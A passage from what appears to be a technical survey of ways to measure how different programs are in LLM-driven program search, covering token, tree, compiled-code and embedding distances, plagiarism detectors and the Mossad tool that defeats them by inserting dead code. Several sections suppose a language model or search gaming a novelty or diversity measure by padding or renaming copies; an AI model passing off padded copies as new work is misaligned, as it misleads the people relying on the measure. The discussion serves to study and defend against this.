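A compressor replaces repeated text with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence, so a near-copy adds little to the compressed size of the joined file. If two programs compress to 400 and 420 bytes and the joined file to 450, their distance is 50/420 = 0.12. Padding roughly follows the earlier formula, with $n$ and $k$ now in compressed bytes. Repetitive padding therefore adds little distance, since a hundred copies of `x = 0` compress to almost nothing, but a language model that writes a hundred different useless lines gets nearly full credit for them. The measure is also noisy on short programs, because the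 compressor's fixed overhead makes up much of the file, and even an exact copy usually scores slightly above zero.

Plagiarism detectors have to detect disguised copies. JPlag, a widely used one, leaves out names and turns each program into a sequence of token types, such as "assignment" or "start of loop". It then finds the longest run shared by the two sequences, marks it as matched, and repeats this with the remaining tokens until no shared run reaches a minimum length, typically around ten tokens. Its usual similarity score is twice the number of matched tokens divided by the sum of the two sequences' lengths.

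JPlag's method handles moved code well. Moving a 20-token block from the start of a 60-token program to its end can take 40 edits, a normalized edit distance of 0.67, whereas JPlag matches both parts and finds no difference. The method is weaker against padding because it ignores matches below a minimum length. A useless statement after every few real ones cuts the shared runs into pieces too short to count, so a little scattered padding can increase the distance more than a long block added at the end.

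### Tree edit distance

Comparing syntax trees only by the type of each node ignores differences in names. Tree edit distance is the smallest number of edits needed to turn one tree into another. An edit can relabel, insert or delete a node, and when a node is deleted, its children move up to its parent. Kaizhong Zhang and Dennis Shasha published the standard algorithm for computing this distance in 1989.

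The algorithm works on forests, meaning ordered rows of trees. Let $v$ and $w$ be the roots of the last trees in forests $F$ and $G$, and let $F_v$ and $G_w$ be those trees. Then

$$\delta(F,G) = \min \begin{cases} \delta(F - v,\; G) + 1 \\ \delta(F,\; G - w) + 1 \\ \delta(F_v - v,\; G_w - w) + \delta(F - F_v,\; G - G_w) + [v \neq w] \end{cases}$$

The three lines correspond to deleting $v$, inserting $w$, and pairing $v$ with $w$. Pairing them splits the problem in two, because descendants of $v$ can then match only descendants of $w$.

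In Python's own syntax tree, the base program has 53 nodes (leaving out the markers for whether code reads or writes a variable). With names ignored, the distances are:

| Program | Node edits | Nodes in the larger tree | Tree distance | Token distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed | 0 | 53 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Padded | 19 | 72 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Restructured | 27 | 74 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Farthest | 0 | 53 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
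| Outward | 4 | 53 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Tail-swapped | 18 | 71 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

When the tree comparison ignores all names, the distance for the renamed program drops to zero, as it should. But the distance for the farthest-city program also drops to zero, because `argmin` and `argmax` are both function names and ignoring them makes the program identical to the nearest-city one. Ignoring variable names but keeping library function names gives the farthest-city program a distance of 1/53, or 0.02, which is correctly above zero but still far below any practical threshold. The other four distances barely change. Padding adds nodes just as it adds tokens, so the formula $k/(n+k)$ holds with $n$ and $k$ counted in nodes.

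The algorithm is also slower. Its running time grows with the product of the two tree sizes, multiplied for each tree by its depth or its number of leaves, whichever is smaller. Two trees the size of the base program, which is ten levels deep, need up to about 280,000 steps, compared with 5,000 for the token table. A common remedy is to narrow the candidates with a faster measure first. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the human program closest to each generated one. The search finds the 100 most similar human programs by token overlap and runs the Zhang–Shasha algorithm only on those. A program archive could use the same two stages, though a disguised copy that shares few tokens with the original might never reach the second.

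### Sets of subtrees

Cutting each tree into small subtrees and comparing the two collections avoids most of this cost. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, take all subtrees up to height 4 and use the Jaccard distance

$$D(x,y) = 1 - \frac{|S_x \cap S_y|}{|S_x \cup S_y|}$$

where $S_x$ is the collection of subtrees of program $x$, including repeats.

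For example, outward changes the base's lookup from `d[path[-1]][c]` to `d[start][c]`. With names ignored, these expressions have eight and five subtrees up to height 4, and they share only three, all single names. The union has ten members, so the Jaccard distance is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70. Tree edit distance gives 4/9 = 0.44 for the same pair. A small change deep in a tree alters every subtree that contains it, so subtree distances tend to be higher, and a threshold chosen for one measure doesn't work for the other.

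*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a slightly different version, which divides the number of unique subtrees in the two programs by the total number. Under this version, two identical programs with no internal repeats score 0.5, because every subtree occurs twice. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) rescales the ratio so that identical programs score zero. Scores from studies that use different versions are therefore not directly comparable.

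If a copy is padded with a hundred repeats of one useless line, a collection that keeps repeats counts the line a hundred times, while a plain set counts it once. The ratio in Shypula and colleagues falls, because the repeats increase only the total. Padding with varied lines avoids both the single count and the drop in the ratio.

*Structurally Diverse Sampling for Sample-Efficient Training and Comprehensive Evaluation* (2022) argues for subtrees of limited size because whole-program templates are too coarse and pairs of neighboring nodes too fine. But small subtrees carry little information about order, so two programs that run the same statements in a different order can share every subtree up to height 4, even if the order changes the answer. Subtrees can also include or omit names and values. Omitting them makes different programs overlap more and loses detail, as *Measuring LLM Code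 Generation Stability via Structural Entropy* (2025) points out, and farthest is a good example of the lost detail.

In *AuPair*, Mavalankar, Mansoor and colleagues (2025) compare a program with its parent instead of with an archive. They had language models repair each faulty program 32 times and measured diversity by counting the distinct subtrees that appeared in the repairs but not in the original. Their method of choosing examples for the prompt always raised the repair score relative to plain repeated sampling. It raised diversity only for the two stronger models they plotted, both from the Gemini family. For the two Gemma models, diversity fell while the repair score rose, so better repairs didn't require more varied syntax.

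### CodeBLEU as a mixture

CodeBLEU averages four similarities, usually with equal weights:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \tfrac14\,(\text{BLEU} + \text{BLEU}_{\text{keywords}} + \text{Match}_{\text{tree}} + \text{Match}_{\text{data flow}})$$

The second part is a version of BLEU that gives more weight to keywords such as `while`. The tree part is the share of matching subtrees, ignoring names. The data-flow part compares which variables get their values from which others, also ignoring names.

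Renaming leaves the last two parts at 1. If both text parts are about 0.30, renamed scores (0.30 + 0.30 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.65, a distance of 0.35. For farthest, the text parts are about 0.96 and the others are 1, so the distance is 0.02. Averaging the four parts halves the penalty for renaming, but renamed is still many times as far from the base as farthest is. No choice of weights can fix this, because none of the four parts both ignores names and detects the switch from `argmin` to `argmax`. Padding lowers all four parts. It is therefore unsurprising that CodeBLEU put Zhang and Lu's two nearest-city programs far apart.

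### Catching repeats and measuring variety

These measures are among the best for finding repeats. They need no test inputs, they work on programs that crash or would be unsafe to run, and they give the same result every time. An exact copy has distance zero under all the edit and tree distances, so even a simple filter can catch it and skip its evaluation. These measures can also show that a system is not producing literal repeats.

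Yang and colleagues used normalized Levenshtein distance in this way. TurboEvolve prompts the model for several distinct programs in one reply, and they measured the distance between 2,299 pairs of programs from the same reply on the circle-packing task. No two programs were identical, and only 1.91% of the pairs were within 0.10 of each other. This is good evidence against literal repetition within a reply, but they didn't compare the programs with those in the archive, which a search can also repeat. The mean distance of 0.391 is harder to interpret, because renaming alone or replacing `argmin` with a loop can produce a distance of about that size. Yang and colleagues also warn that distance between code does not imply different meaning.

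Tree distance can also measure the variety of a model's correct answers. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) had a model write five solutions to each programming problem, one after another, each time showing it the earlier ones and asking for something different. They then trained the model on each solution as if the model had written that solution independently. The control model trained on five solutions that it had written without seeing the others. To see whether training on the sequential solutions made the model's answers more varied, they took the first ten attempts at each problem, computed the Zhang–Shasha distance between each pair that passed the tests, and divided by the size of the largest tree for that problem.

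| Benchmark | Original model | Control | Trained on varied solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.264 |
| MBPP+ | 0.051 | 0.058 | 0.286 |
| DS-1000 | 0.057 | 0.073 | 0.308 |

Tree distance alone can't establish Fithian and colleagues' conclusion that the new variety is structural rather than superficial. Suppose nine of ten solutions are identical and the tenth is the same program padded to ten times its size. Nine of the 45 pairs then have a distance of 0.90 and the rest have zero, so the mean is 0.18, well above the original model's scores in the table. Their training didn't directly encourage padding, since it didn't reward distance, but the model could easily answer a request for "a different solution" with a longer version of the same one.

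Running the programs gives stronger evidence. The original model failed all 200 attempts at each of 600 problems, and the retrained model solved 244 of those problems, which it could not have done by padding or renaming. The tree distance also helped predict how much a model would gain from the training, since across nine models, those whose solutions varied least at the start generally gained the most.

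Karouzos and colleagues compared correct solutions to the HumanEval problems from a language model, Olmo 3 Instruct, before and after a stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers. The mean subtree distance rose from 0.591 to 0.674, while the mean distance between code embeddings fell from 0.167 to 0.113. The same thing happened on MBPP, another set of programming problems. The model may have come to write the same few solutions in more varied ways, but these distances alone are not enough to confirm that.

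## Rewriting code into a standard form before comparing

Rewriting every program into a standard form before comparing them, with uniform names, comments and similar details, can keep trivial changes from affecting edit distances and the other syntactic measures. The archive should still keep the original code, because its comments and names can help the language model generate new programs.

### Six steps and what each can erase

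| Step | Rewrite it undoes | Real difference it can erase |
|---|---|---|
| Strip comments and formatting | added comments, new line breaks | almost none |
| Rename variables | new names | none, if each variable gets its own new name |
| Fold constants | `1 - 2` in place of `-1` | rounding, if the tool also regroups sums |
| Delete dead code | padding | side effects, such as drawing a random number |
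| Order commutative operands | `start != c` in place of `c != start` | the order in which `+` joins two lists |
| Abstract literals | changed numbers | any choice that depends on a number |

Parsing Python code and printing it again removes comments and formatting, though documentation strings must be handled separately. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes mutants, which are slightly altered copies of a program used to check whether its tests catch mistakes. Some mutants differed from the original only in their comments, which could easily mislead the model used to recognize harmless changes. Removing comments before comparing the programs would have let the system discard these mutants without consulting a model.

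The usual way to rename variables is to number them in order of appearance. The base and renamed route programs then both become:

```python
def route(v0, v1):
    v2 = [v0]
    v3 = [v4 for v4 in range(len(v1)) if v4 != v0]
    while v3:
        v5 = np.argmin([v1[v2[-1]][v4] for v4 in v3])
        v2.append(v3.pop(v5))
    return v2
```

Giving every variable the same name would be simpler, but it would make `return a - b` and `return b - a` identical. Library names such as `argmin` also have to stay unchanged, or the "farthest" variant would become identical to the base program.

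Padding can change how a program's variables are numbered. In the padded program, `total` appears early and becomes `v3`, so the number of every later variable goes up by one. This raises the token distance to the base from 0.23 to about 0.33. The tool should therefore number the variables again after it deletes dead code.

Folding constants turns `path[1 - 2]` back into `path[-1]`. It also exposes dead code, since a condition such as `1 > 2` becomes `False` and the code under it can be removed. Some tools regroup sums, for example turning `x + 0.1 + 0.2` into `x + 0.3`. That can change the last digit of the result, which is enough to change which of two equally near cities a program chooses.

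To delete `total` from the padded program, a tool has to work backward from the `return` statement and keep only what the returned route depends on. Looking for variables that the program never reads would not be enough, because the program reads `total` every time it adds to it. Once both lines are gone, the padded program is identical to the base. The tool also has to account for side effects. A call to a random-number generator looks dead if its result is unused, but deleting it changes every later random choice.

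Sorting operands is safe for `c != start` but not always for `+`, which joins lists in Python as well as adding numbers. `path + left` and `left + path` put the cities in different orders, so a tool that sorts operands without checking their types would treat two different routes as the same.

Abstracting literals is the riskiest step. The first city in `path` is always the start, so a programmer could write outward with `d[path[0]][c]` instead of `d[start][c]`. It would then differ from the base only by using `0` instead of `-1`, so replacing all numbers with a placeholder would make the two programs identical.

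Renaming and dead-code removal change the token distances from the base as follows:

| Program | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Padded | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Restructured | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Farthest | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Outward | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Tail-swapped | 0.22 | 0.22 |

A novelty filter with a threshold of 0.10 now rejects two of the three copies but still admits `restructured`. It misses as much novelty as before, rejecting both `farthest` and `outward`, because removing trivial differences does not enlarge a real difference of one word.

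### Hashes and skeletons

A search that only needs to catch exact repeats can check whether two standard forms are equal. A hash function turns each form into a short code, which is the same for identical forms and almost certainly different otherwise. The search can then look up a new program among thousands of archived ones in a single step, without computing distances.

Tu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows*, combine a hash with a more gradual comparison. They had trained a model to reason in vectors instead of words and wanted to know whether its solutions to programming problems were more varied. Their similarity between programs $a$ and $b$ is

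$$s(a,b) = \tfrac12 \cos(\phi(a), \phi(b)) + \tfrac12\,[h(a) = h(b)]$$

Here $\phi$ counts how often each type of node in the syntax tree is the parent of each other type, and $h$ is the hash of the tree after renaming local variables and removing comments and documentation strings. The bracket is 1 if the hashes are equal and 0 otherwise.

Renamed has a similarity of 1 to the base, as it should. Farthest has the same node types as the base but a different hash, so its similarity is 0.50. This clearly separates it from the base, which no edit distance did. Padded comes out slightly below 0.50. However, any difference that remains in the standard form lowers the similarity to 0.50 or less, so the two useless lines in Padded count for slightly more than Farthest's new rule for choosing cities.

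Tu and colleagues compared eight correct solutions to each of four problems. The mean similarity was 0.469 for their model and 0.548 for the model they had started from. This is weak evidence of greater variety, since similarity fell by 0.156 on one problem and by less than 0.02 on each of the others. (Those four drops average 0.046, which doesn't match the overall drop of 0.079.)

A program skeleton is a much coarser standard form that keeps only the control flow and the nesting. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) define one for a small language for steering an agent around a grid. Their tool replaces every action with `ACTION`, every direction with `DIR`, every test of the surroundings with `PRED` and every logical operator with `BOOL`. For example, `IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD)` becomes `IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION)`.

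An agent that turns left at walls and one that turns right therefore share a skeleton, although the agents may end up in different places. That makes skeletons a poor basis for rejecting programs. They are better for checking whether a model is writing new structures or filling in old ones, which is how Gurkan and colleagues use them.

### Comparing compiled programs

Optimizing compilers fold constants and delete dead code. In *Trivial Compiler Equivalence*, Papadakis, Jia and colleagues (2015) used these optimizations to find mutants that behave exactly like the original program. Such mutants waste testers' time because no test can catch them. The method compiles both programs and checks whether the machine code is identical. Programs with identical machine code behave identically, so the check never merges two programs that behave differently.

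Papadakis and colleagues tested the check on 18 C programs for which people had identified 990 equivalent mutants by hand. It caught 10% of them without compiler optimization and about 30% with it. At the highest optimization level, the share ranged from 9% to 100% across programs. More optimization didn't always help. For insertion sort, the lowest level caught 11 of 19 equivalent mutants, while the higher levels caught only 7.

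They also tested 129,161 mutants of six large open-source programs. About 7% compiled to the same code as the original, and another 21% duplicated some other mutant. Duplicates among mutants are more relevant to a program search, where a new program may repeat any member of the archive. Compiling and comparing took less than three seconds per mutant even at the highest optimization level, which is short compared with evaluations that take minutes.

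However, the 30% figure may not apply to program search. Each mutant differed from its original by one small edit, such as `>` changed to `>=`, whereas a language model often rewrites whole functions. Many searches also use Python, whose standard compiler folds constants but keeps unused assignments, so padded and base still differ after compilation.

### Attempts to defeat the checks

Students who copy homework try to make old code look new, and plagiarism researchers have measured how well this works. Moss, a widely used plagiarism detector, ignores comments and spacing and treats all names as the same. It then compares hashes of short, overlapping runs of tokens. In *Mossad*, Devore-McDonald and Berger (2020) changed the names and comments in 30 student programs, and Moss's scores stayed the same. Moving whole functions also had little effect, and similarity never fell below 85%.

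Inserting useless code worked far better. One extra token changes the hash of every run that contains it, so a useless statement every three or four lines leaves few runs intact. Devore-McDonald and Berger's tool, Mossad, automates this:

1. Take a line from the program itself or from a list of about 30 common statements.
2. Insert it at a random place.
3. Keep it if the optimized machine code stays the same.
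4. Stop once Moss's similarity score falls below a target, here 25%.

This usually took less than ten minutes. Moss gave the disguised copies an average similarity of 15%, compared with 26% for the most similar pairs of ordinary student programs. Three other detectors also gave lower averages to pairs that included a disguised copy than to pairs of ordinary programs: 1% versus 28% for JPlag, 6% versus 24% for Sherlock, and 6% versus 45% for Fett.

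The copies also looked different from each other. Devore-McDonald and Berger made 30 copies of each of five programs, and even the most similar pairs of copies averaged 12% similarity. Mossad doesn't check whether each insertion lowers the score, so this kind of padding takes no skill. A search that favors high novelty scores could produce such padding without anyone intending to cheat.

Running Moss on optimized assembly instead of source code undid the insertions in all three projects. This was almost guaranteed, because Mossad keeps only statements that the compiler removes. The method also produced false matches, because compilers add the same standard code to many functions.

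JPlag's developers have since added a defense that needs no compiler. In *Detecting Automatic Software Plagiarism via Token Sequence Normalization*, Sağlam, Brödel and colleagues (2024) build a graph in which each statement points to the statements that read the variables it writes. They mark some statements, such as loops and those that print output, as critical, and delete every statement that has no path to a critical one. They then put neighboring independent statements in a fixed order. In the padded route program, `total` is used only to update itself, so this method deletes both of its lines.

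On four sets of student programs in Java, rewriting the code into a standard form raised the average similarity between disguised copies and their originals from below 25% to over 96%. The similarity of unrelated programs rose by less than one percentage point on average. The extra processing took 0.89 seconds for 626 programs and about 200,000 comparisons, so it would add little time to a program search.

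A second defense, which Sağlam, Niehues and colleagues describe in *Mitigating Obfuscation Attacks on Software Plagiarism Detectors via Subsequence Merging*, joins neighboring matches that inserted or altered code has separated. Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, tested both defenses against a wider range of disguises. Besides inserting statements, they applied automatic refactorings, such as swapping the two branches of an `if` statement and inverting its condition, and had GPT-4 rewrite programs in response to 15 different prompts. These are the median similarities between copies and originals for a tic-tac-toe assignment in Java:

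| Disguise | JPlag alone | With normalization | With merging | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted statements | 5% | >99% | 22% | >99% |
| Refactoring | 14% | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| GPT-4 rewrite | 28% | 28% | 39% | 38% |

Unrelated programs for this assignment had a median similarity of 6% to 8%. Normalization nearly eliminates the effect of inserted statements but does not help with the other two disguises. Merging helps somewhat with all three. In C++, even inserted statements remained a problem, and median similarity was about 40% with normalization alone and 74% with both defenses.

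Rewrites by a language model are the closest match to what happens in a program search. Some of GPT-4's rewrites may have changed what the program did, in which case a lower similarity would be partly correct. But newer models can probably restructure a program more thoroughly than GPT-4 while preserving its behavior. In *Same Same But Different*, Niehues (2025) considers the earlier defenses insufficient against refactoring and proposes converting programs into code property graphs, which combine syntax with control flow and data flow, before comparing them.

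### Code that has no effect only on some data

A tool can include rules for specific refactorings. For example, a rule could replace any loop that keeps the smallest item with a call to `argmin`, which would make the restructured program match the base program. But a program can also sort the cities by distance and take the first, or repeatedly discard the farther of two, and each variant needs another rule. By Rice's theorem, no list of rules can cover every case.

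Some code has no effect only because of the data it meets. Suppose the base's choice of the next city gets an extra term with a tiny weight:

```python
i = np.argmin([d[path[-1]][c] + 1e-9 * d[start][c] for c in left])
```

If all distances are whole numbers below a billion, the extra term is always less than 1, so it can only change the choice between equally near cities. On a map without such ties, the program always returns the same route as the base. Dead-code removal still has to keep the term because `argmin` uses it. The ten extra tokens put the program 10/82 = 0.12 from the base, enough to pass a filter with a threshold of 0.10.

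Deleting the term would be a mistake on other maps. If the table lists cities at 4, 1, 0 and -2 and the trip starts at 0, both programs go to 1 first, and the cities at 4 and -2 are then equally far away. The base picks the one listed first and returns 0, 1, 4, -2. The new program picks the one closer to the start and returns 0, 1, -2, 4, a round trip of length 14 instead of 12.

Zhang and Lu's nearest-city program with the overweighted distance is one such case. A special routine for maps with more than 1,000 cities raises the same problem if the evaluator uses only small maps. The routine never runs during the search, but no tool can delete it without information about which maps the program will get.

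## Distances between code embeddings

An embedding model learns from examples which differences between programs to ignore, while tools that rewrite code into a standard form need a rule for every kind of rewrite.

### From code to vector

An embedding model reads a program's tokens and returns one vector with a fixed number of coordinates, such as 1,024, whatever the program's length. Developers often train these models on pairs that belong together, for example a function and a description of what it does. For a description $q$ and its own code $c^+$, training lowers the loss

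$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(q,\,c^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\cos(q,\,c_j)/\tau}}$$

The sum runs over all $N$ pieces of code in the current training batch, and the constant $\tau$ sets how much the closest ones count. The loss falls as the description's vector moves toward its own code and away from the rest of the batch.

The cosine similarity in this formula also compares finished vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

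Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For $u = (1, 2, 2)$ and $v = (2, 1, 2)$, the dot product is 8 and both lengths are 3, so the similarity is $8/(3 \times 3) = 0.89$. Subtracting it from 1 gives a cosine distance of 0.11.

Embeddings are attractive mainly because they are convenient. A search calls the embedding model once per program, which takes little compute, and can store the result. Comparing a new program with 1,000 archived ones then takes about a million multiplications, far less work than computing 1,000 edit distances between long programs. Like token distances, embedding distances don't require running the programs, but they also tolerate some rewording. One practical limit is input length. CodeBERT, an older model, takes at most 512 tokens, so a search that cuts off longer programs would miss any difference after that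 point.

### Why programs for one task crowd together

Most programs in a training batch do unrelated tasks, so the model learns to separate route planning from date parsing but gets little training in separating two ways of planning a route. If both match the description "find a short round trip", training moves their embeddings toward the same point.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Latent Space*, tested 14 embedding models on two retrieval tasks. In one, the model had to find a solution to the same competition problem in another programming language. In the other, it had to find more code by the same author. The scores are the share of queries for which at least one of the ten nearest programs was a correct match:

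| Model | Same problem | Same author |
|---|---|---|
| CodeR | 0.996 | 0.481 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.991 | 0.323 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.500 | 0.948 |
| Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B | 0.142 | 0.973 |

Across all 14 models, the correlation between the two scores was −0.93. Models like CodeR place solutions to the same problem close together, and a search archive contains only solutions to one problem. Models like Llama-Embed respond more to naming habits and layout, which probably vary little when one language model writes every program. Neither kind seems well suited to distinguishing approaches within a task.

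Measurements on generated programs mostly confirm the crowding. *ATLAS* (Yazdani, Omidvar and colleagues, 2026) had four language models write sets of 50 algorithms for a vehicle-routing problem and a scheduling problem. With plain repeated sampling, the mean similarity within a set was between 0.90 and 0.97, and the mean similarity to the nearest other program was between 0.96 and 0.99. A filter that rejected everything above 0.95 would therefore reject much of each set.

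The band is narrower for some tasks than for others. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) reports the average similarity between all programs from a search, using 12 simple search systems. The averages were 0.98 for scheduling cloud jobs before a deadline, 0.87 for planning data transfers and 0.74 for circle packing. A threshold of 0.95 is therefore a very strict filter for job scheduling, where even an average pair counts as a near-copy, and a lenient one for circle packing, where the average pair is far below it.

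### ShinkaEvolve's filter and its judge

Lange and colleagues apply their filter before a new program reaches the evaluator:

1. Take the mutable part of the program, which is the code the language model may change.
2. Embed it.
3. Compute its cosine similarity to each program on the same island and keep the highest value.
4. If that value is 0.95 or less, evaluate the program.
5. If it is higher, ask a language model whether the program is meaningfully different, and evaluate it only if the answer is yes.

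Embedding only the mutable part of a program keeps long shared routines from hiding a small change. Taking the highest similarity amounts to a novelty score with $k = 1$, the best choice for catching duplicates. But each program is compared only with others on the same island, so a copy of a program from another island can pass the check.

Sakarvadia and colleagues reprint the prompt for the language model that acts as judge. The judge should consider differences in algorithm, structure, function and implementation, as well as hyperparameters (settings such as a step size) that could affect performance. It should ignore changed variable names, minor formatting, comments, and refactoring that leaves the core logic unchanged.

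Under these instructions, the judge should reject the renamed route program and accept farthest. No threshold on token distance could do both. The restructured program is harder to judge because its new control flow counts as a difference, but the change is arguably just refactoring, which does not count. Under the hyperparameter rule, the judge should also accept a program whose only change is a weight of 0.51 instead of 0.50, if that could affect its score. This suits a search for better constants, but it can fill an archive with minor variants.

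The judge receives only pairs above the threshold. It can accept a real change that the embedding missed, but it can't reject a disguised copy whose similarity has dropped to 0.94. It therefore makes sense to set a lower threshold when using a judge. Each extra judgment requires one call to a language model, which is minor compared with an evaluation of several minutes.

The reliability of such a judge depends partly on whether language models can tell when two programs do the same thing. EquiBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests this with pairs of programs that either always return the same output or sometimes differ. In its hardest category, the best models at the time were right in just over 60% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Current models are much stronger, and the judge's task is easier in one respect, because it doesn't have to determine whether outputs agree on every input. But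 a judge that reads code can still miss a bug that keeps a new idea from affecting the program's behavior.

*CUCo* (Varadharajan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler filter for a system that speeds up programs on graphics processors. The filter rejects any candidate whose similarity to a stored program exceeds an adjustable threshold, and the system then generates another. The stored programs include ones that failed to compile or returned wrong results. A one-line repair of a broken program is usually very similar to the original, so the filter could reject it. Comparing new programs only with working ones would avoid this problem.

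### How far rewrites move an embedding

To measure the effect of rewrites, Sun and colleagues took 100 short functions in each of C++, Java and Python and had GPT-5.4 rewrite them without changing their behavior. There were five kinds of rewrite:

- data and declarations, such as a different way to initialize a variable
- control flow, such as a `while` loop in place of a `for` loop
- functions, such as moving code into or out of a helper function
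- dead code, such as a branch that never runs
- formatting and names

Each kind of rewrite came in three strengths. The researchers kept 4,500 rewrites that each passed 100 tests and a second language model's review, and they inspected a fifth of these by hand. Stronger rewrites moved the embedding further for every model and every kind of rewrite. Dead code and reorganized helper functions moved it most, and changes to control flow moved it least.

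If this holds for the route programs, padded is further from the base than restructured is by embedding distance, whereas it is closer by token distance (0.23 against 0.38). Embeddings and standard forms would then complement each other well, because deleting dead code removes the kind of rewrite that embeddings are most sensitive to, while embeddings are little affected by the new loops that most standard forms can't remove. Results for one embedding model may not carry over to another, since Sun and colleagues found that models with similar retrieval scores could respond very differently to the same rewrite.

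The evidence on renaming is mixed. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that renaming moved the embedding by a cosine distance of only 0.0008. *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for searching C and C++ code, replaces names with neutral or random ones and finds much larger effects when names make up much of the text. For all the models tested, the vectors moved further as the renamed share of the code grew, while the code's length and complexity mattered little. Changing a few names in a long program therefore probably has little effect on its embedding, but replacing every meaningful name with a random string has a much larger one.

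For the same reason, embeddings are likely to understate small but important changes. Switching `argmin` to `argmax` changes one of 72 tokens, so an embedding will probably place the resulting program, farthest, very close to the base, as edit distances do.

A prompt experiment by Yazdani and colleagues offers a more everyday test of tolerance to rewording. They gave the language model randomly chosen personas, such as a designer who "relies on proven, standard approaches". In the programs they inspected, this often changed the names, comments and organization of the code without consistently changing the algorithm. On the routing problem, the mean distance to the nearest program fell slightly for three of the four models and rose by about half for the fourth. When the prompt instead showed three earlier programs and asked for something different, the distance rose by between 68% and 287%.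 The embedding did mostly ignore the change of style. (It had some help, since the researchers had stripped comments from the code first.)

Deliberate attacks are more effective than ordinary rewording. *Fool Me If You Can* (2026) tests six similarity detectors for compiled code on 9,565 behavior-preserving variants of 620 programs. Small, carefully chosen changes often fooled a detector, and attacks could both make versions of one program look different and make different programs look alike. As with padding, a search that favors high distance could find such changes by chance.

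### Whether embeddings recognize an algorithm

Ignoring rewrites is only half of what a good measure has to do. To see whether embeddings also separate different algorithms, Yazdani and colleagues collected 308 generated algorithms for four optimization problems and sorted them by hand into broad families, such as greedy methods and local search. They then checked how often a program's nearest neighbor belonged to the same family:

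| What the model embeds | Nearest neighbor in the same family |
|---|---|
| Code only, ten models | 50–78% |
| Name and description only, five general-purpose models | 89–95% |
| Name, description and code, the same five | 87–95% |

The results for code alone are modest, considering that the researchers left out near-duplicates but chose families that differ in their basic approach. Larger models weren't reliably better, and four of the five models built for code came last.

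Adding the description that the language model wrote along with its program helps a great deal, but part of the advantage may arise because the researchers also used those descriptions to assign the families. Descriptions also report what a program is supposed to do, even if the code does something else. One of Zhang and Lu's two nearest-city programs was meant to consider future moves, but a bug disabled that part, so an embedding of its description would have made it look more novel than it was.

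### Setting a threshold from known pairs

Wang and colleagues' measurements show how known pairs can guide the choice of a threshold:

| Comparison | Cosine distance |
|---|---|
| Original and renamed copy | 0.0008 |
| Original and reformatted copy | 0.0045 |
| Original and copy with longer comments | 0.0333 |
| Two models' solutions to the same task (median) | 0.0728 |

ShinkaEvolve's threshold of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of 0.05, which lies between the last two rows. It would catch all three rewrites, but probably also some of the independent solutions, since half of those are less than 0.0728 apart. If comments were stripped first, a stricter threshold of 0.99 would still catch the renamed and reformatted versions and would wrongly flag fewer independent solutions. It might miss padded copies, which the table doesn't cover.

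(The table also reveals a weakness in Wang and colleagues' own novelty score, which adds the embedding distance to a distance based on shared four-character fragments. The second part can be as high as 1, so it can easily outweigh an embedding distance of 0.07. Renaming then raises the total even though it hardly moves the embedding.)

To set the similarity thresholds for ATLAS, Yazdani and colleagues pooled 800 algorithms per problem from the archives of pilot runs on two problems and read pairs at different similarities. Above 0.95, most pairs were clones, equivalent rewrites, trivial edits or nearly identical parameter settings, so ATLAS always removes one program from each pair. Between 0.90 and 0.95, some pairs differed meaningfully in performance, so ATLAS removes a program only if the two average scores are within 0.01 of each other. This second rule needs scores, so it can keep an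 archive varied but cannot reduce the number of evaluations.

For a new task, a user could combine the two approaches:

1. Collect a few dozen programs from a short pilot run.
2. Make several rewrites of each, including padding and restructuring, and run tests to confirm that the outputs stay the same. (*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025) reviews many kinds of rewrite that researchers have used.)
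3. Pick pairs that a person has read and found to use different approaches. Include some that differ by only a line or two.
4. Embed everything with the model that the search will use, and count the errors at several thresholds.

Suppose that the test gives the shares in the first three columns below, and that of every 1,000 proposals in the search, 400 are rewrites and 600 are new.

| Threshold | Rewrites above it | Different programs above it | Copies rejected per 1,000 | New programs rejected per 1,000 |
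|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 60% | 5% | 240 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 85% | 30% | 340 | 180 |
| 0.90 | 97% | 75% | 388 | 450 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.98 to 0.95 avoids another 100 evaluations, or ten hours at six minutes each, but discards another 150 new programs unseen. Without a judge, that is a bad trade for most searches. With a judge, the lower threshold requires 520 calls per 1,000 proposals, and most of the 180 new programs could survive. The test needs repeating after a change to the task or the embedding model, since either can shift the whole band of similarities.

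### Measuring the variety of a whole archive

Embeddings can also summarize an archive in one number. The Vendi score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng introduced in 2022, estimates how many really different items a collection contains. Put the similarities between all $n$ programs in a table $K$, with ones on the diagonal, and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. They add up to 1, and the score is

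$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

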